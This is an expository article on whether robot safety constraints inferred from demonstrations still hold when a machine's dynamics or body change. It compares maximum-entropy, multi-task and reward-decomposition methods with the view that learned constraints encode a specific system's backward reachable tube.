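# Whether Learned Safety Constraints Carry Over When Dynamics or Embodiment Change

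## Norms, learned constraints and changes of setting

A learned safety constraint is a rule about what a machine must not do that comes from demonstrations or training rather than from a programmer. Roboticists use learning because many such rules are hard to write down and easy to forget. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whatever its task. Few owners would think to state this rule, because any human helper already knows it. Roboticists can instead record people or machines doing the job safely and infer the rule from what they avoid.

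A rule obtained this way comes from one setting, and engineers often want to use it in another, with a different robot, different physics or different tools. Whether it still protects anything there depends on exactly what the machine learned.

Suppose a robot arm learns to clear a table from demonstrations in which the centre of its gripper passes a glass at a distance of 10 cm, never closer. The arm may have learned "do not break the glass" or, equally, "keep the centre of the gripper 10 cm from the glass". That distance suited this arm because its 20 cm wide gripper reaches 10 cm to either side. Watching the arm work would not show which rule it had learned. If the arm had a 4 cm gripper, the 10 cm rule would keep it out of gaps it could safely reach through. With a 30 cm gripper, it would knock the glass over even while following the rule.

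"Do not break the glass" is a norm, meaning a requirement that a demonstrator or designer is trying to meet, stated without reference to a particular body or environment. The 10 cm rule is a proxy. It matches the norm in the setting where the arm learned it, but it depends on a feature of that setting, the width of the gripper. A proxy works as long as the setting stays the same, and it can be more practical than the norm because a robot can measure a distance at every moment but can observe a broken glass only after it has broken.

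A proxy can stop matching its norm when the dynamics or the embodiment changes. The dynamics are how the state of the world changes in response to each action, such as how far the arm coasts after its motors cut out or how much a wet plate slips in its grip. The embodiment is the body or interface through which an agent acts. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) breaks a robot's embodiment down into its kinematics (links, joint limits and reach), its geometry, its limits on speed, torque and braking, and a "dynamics envelope" that includes its stopping distance. The two kinds of change overlap, and a heavier arm usually involves both. A language model's embodiment is an interface, such as a chat window or a set of tool calls, which are structured commands the model uses to act on an outside system.

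Embodiment matters for safety even when two robots accept identical commands. Many control policies specify only where the hand should go, and each robot computes its own joint movements. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) observe in *CrossSafe* that the same hand path can then produce quite different movements in the rest of the arm, so an action that is safe for one robot can be unsafe for another.

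A machine learns a constraint in the source setting and uses it in a different one, the target setting. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow the two settings to differ in their rewards, their dynamics and even their true constraints. If the norm is different in the target, as when a car crosses into a country with another speed limit, carrying the old rule over faithfully doesn't help. The case where the norm stays the same but the rest of the setting changes is harder and more interesting.

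### The constrained decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π, r) is the expected total reward of a run under that policy, usually with later rewards discounted.

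A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), which is never negative, and a threshold ε. The problem becomes:

choose π to maximise J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε

A constraint with a threshold of zero is hard. Since no cost is negative, the expected total can be zero only if the policy has no chance of reaching a state and action that carry a cost. A threshold above zero makes the constraint soft. A policy may then enter even states with very high costs if it does so rarely enough, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If breaking the glass costs 1 and ε is 0.01, then, ignoring discounting, an arm that breaks it once in a hundred runs is within its limit. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider only hard constraints because, they say, safety rules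 and physical limits are often hard.

Both expectations depend on the dynamics, so the same policy with the same cost function can meet the threshold on one robot arm and exceed it on another.

### The inverse problem and its ambiguity

In constraint inference, the learner is given the reward and an expert's demonstrations, and it searches for a cost under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Yue and colleagues call any such cost feasible. Researchers usually assume the reward is known because, if the reward were unknown too, many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same demonstrations.

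The learner infers constraints from rewards that the expert passed up. If the expert is competent at maximising reward, any action that would have earned more than the expert's own must break a constraint. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the lower one, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge. The learner trains in a simulator without a lion, notices that the expert gave up reward, and concludes that the lower bridge is off limits. That conclusion is sound, but it uses the bridge as a proxy for the lion, which the learner knows nothing about. If the lion moved to the upper bridge, the learned rule would wrongly forbid the lower bridge and allow the upper one.

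Passed-up rewards give no evidence about actions that the expert had no reason to take. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) included a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left in a simulated grid world. Their algorithm never found the ban, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. Kim and colleagues make the more general point that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them. Liu and colleagues draw three different forbidden regions around the same demonstrated path, each of which validly explains it.

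Among the costs that fit, there is always one that forbids everything the expert did not do. Worse, a naive learner will prefer it. Scobee and Sastry assume that an expert follows a permitted trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, C is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C leaves open. Forbidding a trajectory that no expert demonstrated leaves the numerator alone and shrinks Z(C), so the demonstrations become more probable. Suppose there are five equally good routes across the table and the demonstrations show only one. With all five open, that route has a probability of one fifth. With the other four forbidden it has a probability of one, and the second hypothesis wins. If nothing limits the choice of C, the best fit is always the most restrictive set compatible with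 the data.

Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to limit this. A designer can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalise large ones. Their own method adds one small constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little, which helps to a degree. When they recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method located the obstacle but also wrongly marked three unobstructed squares of floor. Kim and colleagues instead collect demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint, so that together the experts visit more of the permitted states.

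Even a small constraint is not necessarily a norm. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because that is the legal limit, and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s², because its engine cannot. Their method treats both limits as constraints, which is correct for predicting that car's behavior. In a car with a stronger engine, the speed limit still applies but the old acceleration limit does not. The demonstrations do not show which limit comes from the law and which from the engine.

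The learner's dynamics model is another source of error, because it is used to predict what else the expert could have done. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the dynamics from the demonstrations and analyse how errors in that model shift the recovered constraint. If the model overstates an arm's agility, for instance, the learner might infer a stricter constraint from what was only ordinary caution.

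A constraint is identifiable when no rival explanation fits the data equally well. More demonstrations or more varied tasks can bring a learner closer to that in the source setting, but they do not distinguish the two rules in the glass example. On the original arm, "do not hit the glass" and "stay 10 cm away" forbid exactly the same gripper positions, so they have the same cost function over those positions. They differ only when the gripper is changed. A learner could therefore recover that function perfectly without identifying which rule it had learned.

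### Three ways to fail, and two kinds of error

When a constraint works in the source setting but fails in the target, the learner may have inferred the wrong norm. This happened with the rule about the lower bridge and the limit on acceleration. In both cases, the learner mistook something specific to the source setting for the requirement itself. Correcting this error requires better evidence about what the expert was trying to avoid.

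Sometimes the norm is also right but its boundary needs recomputing. Control engineers call the states in which the norm has already been broken the failure set; here, those are the states in which the arm has hit the glass. A moving arm has to brake or turn before it reaches the glass, so it needs a safety margin, whose size depends on its speed, weight and brakes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, which does not depend on the dynamics, from the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states from which a given system can no longer avoid failure. An arm that needs 12 cm to stop and one that needs 3 cm can follow the same norm with different margins. Recomputing the margin for a new arm requires a decent model of that arm but no new demonstrations.

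Finally, the policy may fail to comply even when the norm and the boundary are both right. Qadri and colleagues note that a constraint taken from one system can leave another with no feasible policy. Similarly, no policy can move a gripper safely between two glasses if the only gap is narrower than the gripper. Sometimes a safe policy exists but the trained policy does not comply, perhaps because the real motors respond more slowly than the simulated ones did. In either case, more demonstrations of what to avoid would not help, and someone has to change the controller, the hardware or the task.

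All of these can look the same from a distance, because each can end in a broken glass. The constraint itself can be wrong in only two ways. It can forbid what the norm permits (over-restriction), as the 10 cm rule does with the slim gripper, or permit what the norm forbids (a missed violation), as the same rule does with the wide gripper. A rule can make both errors on the same robot. With a slim gripper on a long arm, the 10 cm rule would keep the hand needlessly far from the glass while allowing the elbow to sweep towards it. A policy that cannot comply is a separate problem, because it may break the norm even when the constraint has neither error.

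Over-restriction is easier to overlook than missed violations, which do visible damage. Yue and colleagues remark that blocking every action off the expert's path is a trivial way to be safe, and that it sacrifices performance. A test that counted only violations, such as broken glasses, would still give that solution a perfect score.

### The main positions

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks, attacks and defences, reports that engineers frequently build safety measures for one robot, task or environment, and that the field has no shared way of thinking about safety across different bodies. There are several competing positions on what that shared approach should be.

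Anwar and colleagues expect learned constraints to carry over because constraints are often part of the environment and apply to every agent in it, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already proposed learning constraints that hold across tasks, such as the requirement that a self-driving car keep clear of an accident wherever it is going. Yue and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a hard constraint remains effective in a new environment where a penalty included in the reward may not.

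By contrast, Qadri and colleagues argue that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set, so the result depends on the dynamics of the system that gave the demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of inferring an expert's reward. They treat varied dynamics as the remedy, because demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve ambiguity that remains under only one.

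Tabbara and colleagues propose a single safety model for many robots, with each robot's body as one of its inputs. By contrast, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* argues that robots may share perception and prediction but must each keep their own stopping distances, footprints and joint limits.

Engineers who move controllers from simulation to hardware often suspect a fault in the simulator before one in the constraint, and they train across many simulated versions of the dynamics, which is called domain randomization. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that when language models gain tools, a refusal in chat does not reliably predict that the model will refrain from the corresponding tool call.

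## The case that learned constraints carry over

If a constraint belongs to the environment, as a speed limit does, a learner that infers it from one agent's behaviour should be able to apply it to agents with different bodies and goals. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) argues that reusing constraints would also be practical, because engineers would not have to learn a new cost function for every kind of agent.

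Constraint inference is meant to keep only the prohibition from the expert's behavior, so the new agent does not have to move like the old one. An agent that copied the expert's actions would also copy a gait and reach suited to a different body. With constraint inference, the new agent trains in its own body, for its own reward, and finds its own way of staying within the constraint. Anwar and colleagues think that most goals have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". A designer can usually write the task as a simple reward, so their method learns only the prohibitions. On this view, when the dynamics change, the planner has to find another route, but the constraint stays the same.

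For a learned constraint to carry over, both agents must share the terms that describe it, such as positions on a map. The learner must also have separated the constraint from everything else that shaped the demonstrations, which is much harder.

### Maximum-entropy constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one forbidden state and action at a time, so it needs a finite list of states and a known model of the dynamics. A robot with continuously varying joint angles has no such list. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the list with a neural network, which gives each state and action a score g(s, a) between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a whole trajectory, g(ξ), is the product of the scores along it, so one forbidden step is enough to bring it close to zero. The probability that the expert follows trajectory ξ becomes

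P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) · g(ξ) / Z(g)

where R(ξ) is the total reward, as before, and Z(g) is the sum of exp(R) · g over all trajectories.

Training looks for the network weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Nobody can calculate Z(g) for a real robot, because it runs over every possible trajectory, but its gradient is manageable. The reward does not depend on the network's weights and drops out, which leaves

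∇L = E_expert[∇ log g(ξ)] − E_π[∇ log g(ξ)]

Here L is the average log-probability of the demonstrations. The first average is over the demonstrations, and the second is over trajectories from a policy π that seeks reward while obeying the current version of the constraint. The learner can estimate both averages from samples, so it needs a simulator to run π but doesn't need equations for the dynamics.

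The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train π to maximise reward while keeping its expected learned cost, 1 − g, under a small limit.
2. Run π in the simulator and collect its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network along the gradient, which raises g where the expert went and lowers it where π went.
4. Reuse the same trajectories for several more adjustments, correcting for the change in g, and go back to step 1 once g has drifted too far from the version that trained π.

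In the example of the lion and the two bridges, the first π crosses the lower bridge because nothing forbids it. The expert never crosses that bridge, so step 3 lowers g there. After retraining, π takes the upper bridge as the expert does, so the two averages cancel out and learning stops.

The limit in step 1 must be above zero. The network's scores never quite reach 1, so every action has a small cost and a zero limit would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues also add a term that favours scores near 1, to counter the tendency to forbid everything the expert did not do. The samples still give no direct information about states that neither the expert nor π visits. The network's scores for those states are extrapolations, and a new agent with a different goal may well visit them.

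The formula for P(ξ) is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. If outcomes are partly random, exp(R(ξ)) gives extra weight to trajectories that earn high reward by luck, as though the agent could control those outcomes. Baert and colleagues instead use causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given its current state. They compared the methods in a grid world where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring square regardless of its action. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and broke the constraint slightly more often, while two methods based on the original formula became much worse.

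### From the Ant to other bodies

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors and a state of 113 numbers. It earns reward for moving away from its starting point, and moving backwards is easier for it than moving forwards. The experimenters therefore forbade every position with x < −3, which closed off the easy direction. The learner received 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each from an expert that stayed within this boundary.

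They then imposed the learned constraint on two other agents. The first was the same Ant with the motors of two legs switched off, which keeps the state description but changes the dynamics. The second was the Point, a much simpler robot that earns reward for circling the origin counter-clockwise at a distance of 10 units. About two-fifths of that circle lies beyond the forbidden line, so the Point cannot complete it without violating the constraint. Most of the 113 numbers in the Ant's state description refer to parts the Point does not have, so for this test the researchers retrained the constraint on the Ant's x and y coordinates alone.

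Anwar and colleagues measured violations per step, and they measured reward in a version of the environment that ends the run at the first violation. Both new agents performed at expert level with the maximum-entropy constraint, but not with the constraints learned by two other methods. One of these methods was a plain classifier that told expert trajectories from unconstrained ones, and the other adapted an imitation method called GAIL. Agents trained under either of these constraints committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, even though that agent's runs ended at its first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both constraints forbade too much.

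On the original Ant, the GAIL variant had done as well as the maximum-entropy method. Its over-restriction hurt performance only after the transfer, when the agent or the goal changed.

Baert and colleagues repeated both tests with ten random seeds instead of five, and added another comparison method, which represents its uncertainty about the constraint with a probability distribution. Their causal method did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' and far better than the other two, on both reward and violations. Results in the source setting again did little to predict these differences. On the original Ant, their method averaged a reward of 7,338 with no violations, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of the others.

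The two sets of results disagree about the GAIL variant. It was safe but useless in Anwar and colleagues' runs, whereas in Baert and colleagues' runs it also did much worse on violations. The same kind of learner can apparently err in either direction after a transfer, depending on how it was set up.

Together, the experiments are decent evidence that a learned constraint can still work when transferred to another body. But they test an easy case, since a straight line at a fixed coordinate depends on the agent's body about as little as a constraint can. Baert and colleagues note that the available benchmarks use relatively simple constraints, often on location, and call for harder ones, such as constraints that involve several objects.

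### Several tasks, one constraint

Over-restriction was what sank the rivals in Anwar and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues counter it by fitting one constraint to several tasks at once. They set up a game in which a separate policy for each task seeks reward, while the learner looks for a single cost function c that all of them must respect. Leaving out a term that keeps the search stable, the learner chooses c to maximise

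Σ_k [ J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) ]

where k runs over the tasks, π_k^E is the expert's policy for task k, and π_k is a policy that the learner found for the same task under an earlier guess at c. The learner considers only cost functions under which every expert counts as safe.

In the example of the table with five equally good routes, if a second task sends the expert along a different route, we can rule out every cost function that forbids that route.

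Kim and colleagues tried this with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but every step it spent doing so counted as a violation, and the ten tasks differed in where it had to go. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum did not help. A network trained on all ten tasks together recovered roughly the true walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts on both reward and violations.

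Ten tasks were enough for this maze, but the conditions for recovering a constraint exactly are strict. Kim and colleagues show that a learner can recover the cost function, up to its scale, if it has as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves would need 400 experts. Each expert must also be optimal for its task, and the constraint must restrict what it does. Kim and colleagues consider these conditions too demanding and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, the learned constraint will keep the agent nearly as safe as the experts on average, and the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

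The proofs assume the same dynamics in every task. More tasks can therefore show that the expert skipped a corridor because its goal lay elsewhere, but not that its legs were too wide for the corridor, since the same legs performed all ten tasks.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses several tasks, but its method, CoCoRL, does not require knowledge of the experts' rewards or of how the environment behaves. CoCoRL treats the demonstrated behaviours and any mixture of them as safe, and everything else as unsafe. Mixtures are safe because their expected cost is an average of the expected costs of the behaviours they combine. If two policies each have an expected cost below the threshold ε, an agent that picks one at random at the start of each run also has an expected cost below ε.

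Lindner and colleagues' method guarantees safety even if the experts performed their tasks badly, provided they acted safely. They prove that it converges to the true safe set when the experts are near-optimal. They tested it in grid worlds and a driving simulation, and report that the constraints transferred safely to other tasks and environments, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

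Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour cannot really generalise, and might do extremely badly on a new task. The objection is strongest when demonstrations are few, because CoCoRL starts with the tightest constraints the data allow and relaxes them only as more demonstrations arrive. Kim and colleagues' learner can permit behaviour that no expert showed, but it needs the rewards and a sensible family of candidate constraints, and it can mistakenly permit unsafe behaviour. Under new dynamics, CoCoRL's argument about mixtures also requires that the old policies still stay below ε. A policy that did so on the old robot may exceed ε on a heavier one, and a mixture that includes it may then exceed ε too.

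### Separating the task from the constraint

Both the maximum-entropy method and Kim and colleagues' game take the reward as given. But a designer may know roughly what the task involves and not know the exact reward the demonstrator was following, and an error in the reward will distort the inferred constraint. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer the reward and the constraint together and then separate them.

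Their method first uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a total reward r that explains the demonstrations. It then splits this into a task reward and a remainder:

r = r_task + r_rest

The designer chooses which features r_task may depend on. In a test where a robot carried an object on a tray, these were the positions of the tray and the goal. Using only the chosen features, the method fits r_task so that the policy that follows it alone is as close as possible to the policy that follows r. Whatever behaviour r_task cannot explain is attributed to the constraint, which has −r_rest as its cost. For a new task, the designer supplies a new r_task, and the robot trains under a cost limit equal to the highest cost at any step of the demonstrations.

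In the tray test, the object must not tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues learned this constraint from 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 simulated environments with three types of object, two of them new. A new object changes the dynamics because it wobbles and topples differently when the tray moves. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and with the new objects its success rate was up to 72% higher than that of the next best approach.

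The next best approach was Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, whose success rate fell drastically when the object changed. This is a setback for the simple version of the view, because the same method had transferred well from the Ant to the Point but transferred poorly to a different object on the same tray. Jang and colleagues attribute the failure to the learned constraint including parts of the old task. In a separate set of reaching tasks, they compared each method's inferred constraint with the true task reward. The correlation was close to zero for their own method, as it should be if the constraint contains nothing of the task, and high for the others.

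Jang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. The arm learned the constraint from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. Only the constraint transferred, so the arm had to relearn how to move the tray with the new object. They built a motorised mechanism to stand the object up whenever it fell over during training. Such falls are acceptable with a 3D-printed block, but a robot that carries boiling water would have to practise in a simulator.

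The split also depends on which task features the designer chooses. Anything in the demonstrations that those features cannot express ends up in the remainder, whether or not it reflects a norm. For example, if the demonstrator moved slowly only because its motors were weak, this method could record the slowness as part of the constraint.

### Reward penalties and explicit constraints

All of these methods except CoCoRL use a constrained solver. Such solvers usually penalise cost by maximising J(π, r − λc), where λ is an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The solver raises λ while the expected cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. Constraint inference therefore involves three nested searches, for the cost c, the weight λ and the policy π, and it can be slow and unstable.

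Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) propose a simpler approach in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since the constraint function c and its multiplier λ appear only as a product, a learner could search for the product directly and add it to the reward as a single correction, Δr = −λc. This reduces the problem to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known starting reward. A blog post about the work, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, describes the two problems as equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions. On simulated control tasks, Hugessen and colleagues found that the simplified method performed as well as earlier ones or better, and was easier to implement and tune.

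Yue and colleagues agree about the source setting and strengthen the case for penalties there. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for an explicit constraint than for a penalty, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. This factor is about 11 for γ = 0.7, the value in their grid worlds, and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, a common choice in robotics. The extra samples are used to work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's.

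They disagree about what happens after a transfer. Their example has two paths to a goal. The path through an unsafe state earns a reward of 2 and the path around it earns 1, but the expert goes around. To reproduce this choice, the learner attaches a penalty of −1 − β to the unsafe state, where β is any positive number. In the target setting, the rewards change slightly, to 2 + β and 1 − β.

| Path | Source reward | Source total with penalty | Target reward | Target total with penalty |
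|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the unsafe state | 2 | 1 − β | 2 + β | 1 |
| Around it | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 1 − β |

With β = 0.1, the safe path scores 1 and the unsafe path 0.9 in the source, but the unsafe path scores higher by the same margin in the target. An explicit hard constraint rules out the unsafe path however the rewards change.

A larger penalty, such as −100, would have survived this change, but nothing in the demonstrations favors it over a smaller one. The expert gave up one unit of reward to avoid the unsafe state, so any penalty beyond −1 fits the demonstrations equally well, and we can't tell from them how much more the expert would have given up. A penalty large enough to outweigh every possible reward is effectively a hard constraint.

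Yue and colleagues also work through a small grid with a reward of 10 at the goal, a forbidden square on the direct route and γ = 0.7. In the source, a penalty of −3 on that square makes the safe move more valuable than the forbidden one, at 2.401 against 1.9. In the target, they double the reward and make some moves less reliable, and the forbidden move becomes more valuable, at 6.8 against 4.046. Doubling the reward alone would also have reversed the order, because the safe move's value would have risen only to 4.802.

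The two-path example shows why a solver with an explicit constraint does better, even though it also uses penalties internally. It carries over c and the threshold but not λ. The target requires a penalty of more than 1 + 2β, and a constrained solver would keep raising λ until the penalty was large enough. Kim and colleagues' method likewise scales the learned constraint differently for each task, and they say this is why simply pooling the demonstrations and applying inverse reinforcement learning would not have been enough. The issue is therefore whether the agent readjusts the size of the penalty in the new setting, which a fixed correction to the reward does not allow.

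Yue and colleagues tested the prediction in four 7-by-7 grid worlds. The agent could move in eight directions and had to reach a goal square while avoiding forbidden ones. In the source settings, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and 5% of moves were random. In the target settings, the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of moves were random. The penalty method learned faster in the source settings, as Hugessen and colleagues would expect, but its policies entered forbidden squares in the target settings. With explicit constraints, violations fell to zero and rewards approached an expert's.

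Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated two-legged runner called the Half-Cheetah, which had to stay out of the region x ≤ −3. The penalty method reached zero violations sooner in the source setting but failed to prevent them in the target, where the explicit constraint did better. The change between settings was mild. The researchers raised the rewards by a tenth and added noise to the runner's observations, but did not change its body or the laws of motion. This test and the grid-world tests each used only three random seeds.

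These results favour explicit constraints mainly when rewards change. If the dynamics change, a soft learned constraint can fail, as another of Yue and colleagues' examples shows. Suppose that entering a certain square has a true cost of 1 and that the threshold is 0.8, leaving out a discount that applies equally to all the figures. The expert avoids the square. A learned cost of 0.85 is consistent with this behaviour, since it is also above the threshold. In the target setting, the move into the square succeeds only 90% of the time, so its expected learned cost falls to 0.765 and its expected true cost to 0.9. The learned constraint now permits the move, even though its expected true cost is still above the threshold.

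The cause is the same as with the penalties. The demonstrations showed that the cost was above 0.8 but not how far above, and the new dynamics made that difference matter. Soft constraints still have an advantage when only the rewards change. In one grid world with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues raised the target reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The penalty method was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the explicit constraint was safe throughout.

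### Where the guarantee stops

Yue and colleagues support the case for hard constraints with a lemma about actions that would earn more than the expert's in both the source and target settings. The true constraints of both settings must therefore forbid these actions. If the learner has estimated the cost accurately enough, the learned constraint will also keep the agent from taking them in the target setting, whatever the new rewards and dynamics.

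The penalty method offers no comparable guarantee. But G is an overlap, and a change of embodiment can make states outside it unsafe. In the glass example, distances below 10 cm are dangerous for both the original gripper and the 30 cm one, so the lemma can apply to them. Distances between 10 and 15 cm were safe for the original gripper but are unsafe for the new one, so they fall outside G, and the learned constraint permits them.

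The lemma concerns only what the agent must avoid, so it does not address over-restriction, the problem with the 4 cm gripper. Yue and colleagues separately bound the reward lost after a transfer, but their bound assumes that the true constraint is the same in both settings and is useful only if the dynamics are similar.

G also leaves out forbidden actions that the expert had no incentive to take, and the learner may have treated these as allowed. A faster arm or a different task could make such an action worth taking.

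The mathematics also assumes that the source and target have the same states and actions, so that a cost learned in one is defined in the other. Two arms with different numbers of joints don't meet this condition until someone finds a description that fits both. Anwar and colleagues found one for the Ant and the Point by keeping only the x and y coordinates, which were all that mattered for their boundary. Two arms reaching near a glass on a table could likewise be described by the position of the gripper's centre, but that omits the gripper's width, which affects whether it hits the glass.

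## The case that a learned constraint is tied to its dynamics

Two machines can have the same state variables and still need different safety boundaries. Suppose a car and a truck are both driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, and the car can brake at 8 m/s² but the truck at only 4 m/s². A vehicle braking at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/2b, so the car needs 25 m and the truck 50 m. The norm, "do not hit the wall", is the same for both, but the truck has to start braking twice as far away. Liu and colleagues give a similar example of cars merging on a highway, where a gap that is safe in slow, dense traffic is too short at high speed or in bad weather.

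Someone who watched only the truck would never see it travelling at 20 m/s within 50 m of the wall. Qadri and colleagues argue that constraint inference turns this pattern into the learned constraint. The learner ends up with "do not get into a state from which this truck must hit the wall". This is a proxy because it depends on the truck's brakes. They argue that this happens even with an optimal expert, complete demonstrations and a perfect learning algorithm.

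### The failure set and the tube

Qadri and colleagues model a machine with the equation

ds/dt = f(s, a, d, t)

where s is the state, a is the control input, t is time and d is a disturbance that covers whatever the model leaves out, such as wind. The failure set F contains the states in which the machine has already broken the norm. The safe set contains every state s₀ that meets the following condition:

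there is a control policy such that, for every disturbance policy and every time t ≥ 0, the trajectory from s₀ stays outside F

The backward reachable tube of the failure set F, written BRT(F), contains every state from which the machine cannot avoid failing. It includes F itself and states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, such as the truck doing 20 m/s with 30 m of clear road ahead when it needs more than that to stop.

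For both vehicles, F is the set of states with x ≤ 0, where x is the distance to the wall. The tube adds every state with x < v²/2b, so it depends on the braking rate b, while F does not.

Control engineers can compute the tube with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let h(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, negative inside it. The controller maximizes the smallest value of h over the whole run, and the disturbance minimizes it. V(s) is that smallest value when both play optimally starting from s, and the tube is the set of states where V is negative. Without disturbances, V for a braking vehicle is x − v²/2b, the distance left when it stops. At 30 m and 20 m/s, V is 5 m for the car and −20 m for the truck.

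### Two constraints, one way of driving

Suppose two equally skilled drivers take the truck down the same road, both in a hurry. One cares only about not hitting the wall, and the other refuses to enter the tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that they will drive the same way.

The driver who never hits the wall can never enter the tube, because from inside it the truck has no sure way of missing the wall. The driver who avoids the tube also avoids the wall, because the tube contains the wall. The two rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, so the same policy earns the most reward under both.

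The same argument applies to any set that contains F and lies inside the truck's tube. The car's tube is such a set, because in any state where the car cannot stop in time, the truck cannot either. The truck's demonstrations therefore fit the wall, the car's tube and the truck's tube equally well. More demonstrations from the truck would not distinguish between these sets, even if they covered more tasks.

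The proof requires a hard constraint and an expert who allows for the worst possible disturbance. A driver who accepts a small risk, or who trusts that the road will not be icy, might enter the tube without violating the constraint.

### Why the learner selects the tube

Since the demonstrations leave a range of constraints open, the result depends on how the learner chooses among them. Qadri and colleagues analyse an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game, with one task, one round and a perfect solver. They add an entropy term to the reward, for both the learner and the expert, which favours policies that keep their choices random. The round then goes as follows:

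1. With no constraint yet, the learner finds the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. The entropy term gives every action some probability, so this policy visits every state, including those inside the failure set.
2. The expert maximises the same quantity while obeying the true constraint. It visits every state outside the tube with some probability and never enters the tube.
3. The learner chooses a cost function c that separates the two sets of visited states. It maximises the average of log σ(c(s⁺) − c(s⁻)), where s⁺ is a state from the learner's policy, s⁻ is a state from the expert's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

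Only the learner's policy visits states inside the tube, so raising the cost c there always improves the fit, and the best value of c is infinite. The expert's visits keep c finite everywhere else, so the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

This learner forbids every state that its own policy visits and the expert's never does, so it selects the largest set in the range. A learner that favours small constraints, such as Scobee and Sastry's, might select a set smaller than the tube, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for the smaller set over the larger one.

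The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. No human driver covers every safe combination of position, heading and speed, though Qadri and colleagues describe their assumptions, apart from the perfect solver, as fairly mild. If the expert could have entered a state safely but never did, the same procedure gives that state an infinite cost too. The learned constraint therefore matches the tube only in the best case, and gaps in the demonstrations make it larger than the tube.

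### The simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars, whose states consisted of position and heading. Each car had to drive between various start and goal points without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. The speed and turning controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 for the agile car and from −0.7 to 0.7 for the sluggish one. For each car, the researchers trained an expert that knew where the obstacle was, recorded about 200 demonstrations, and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on them. They also computed each car's true tube numerically on a grid of 8 million states.

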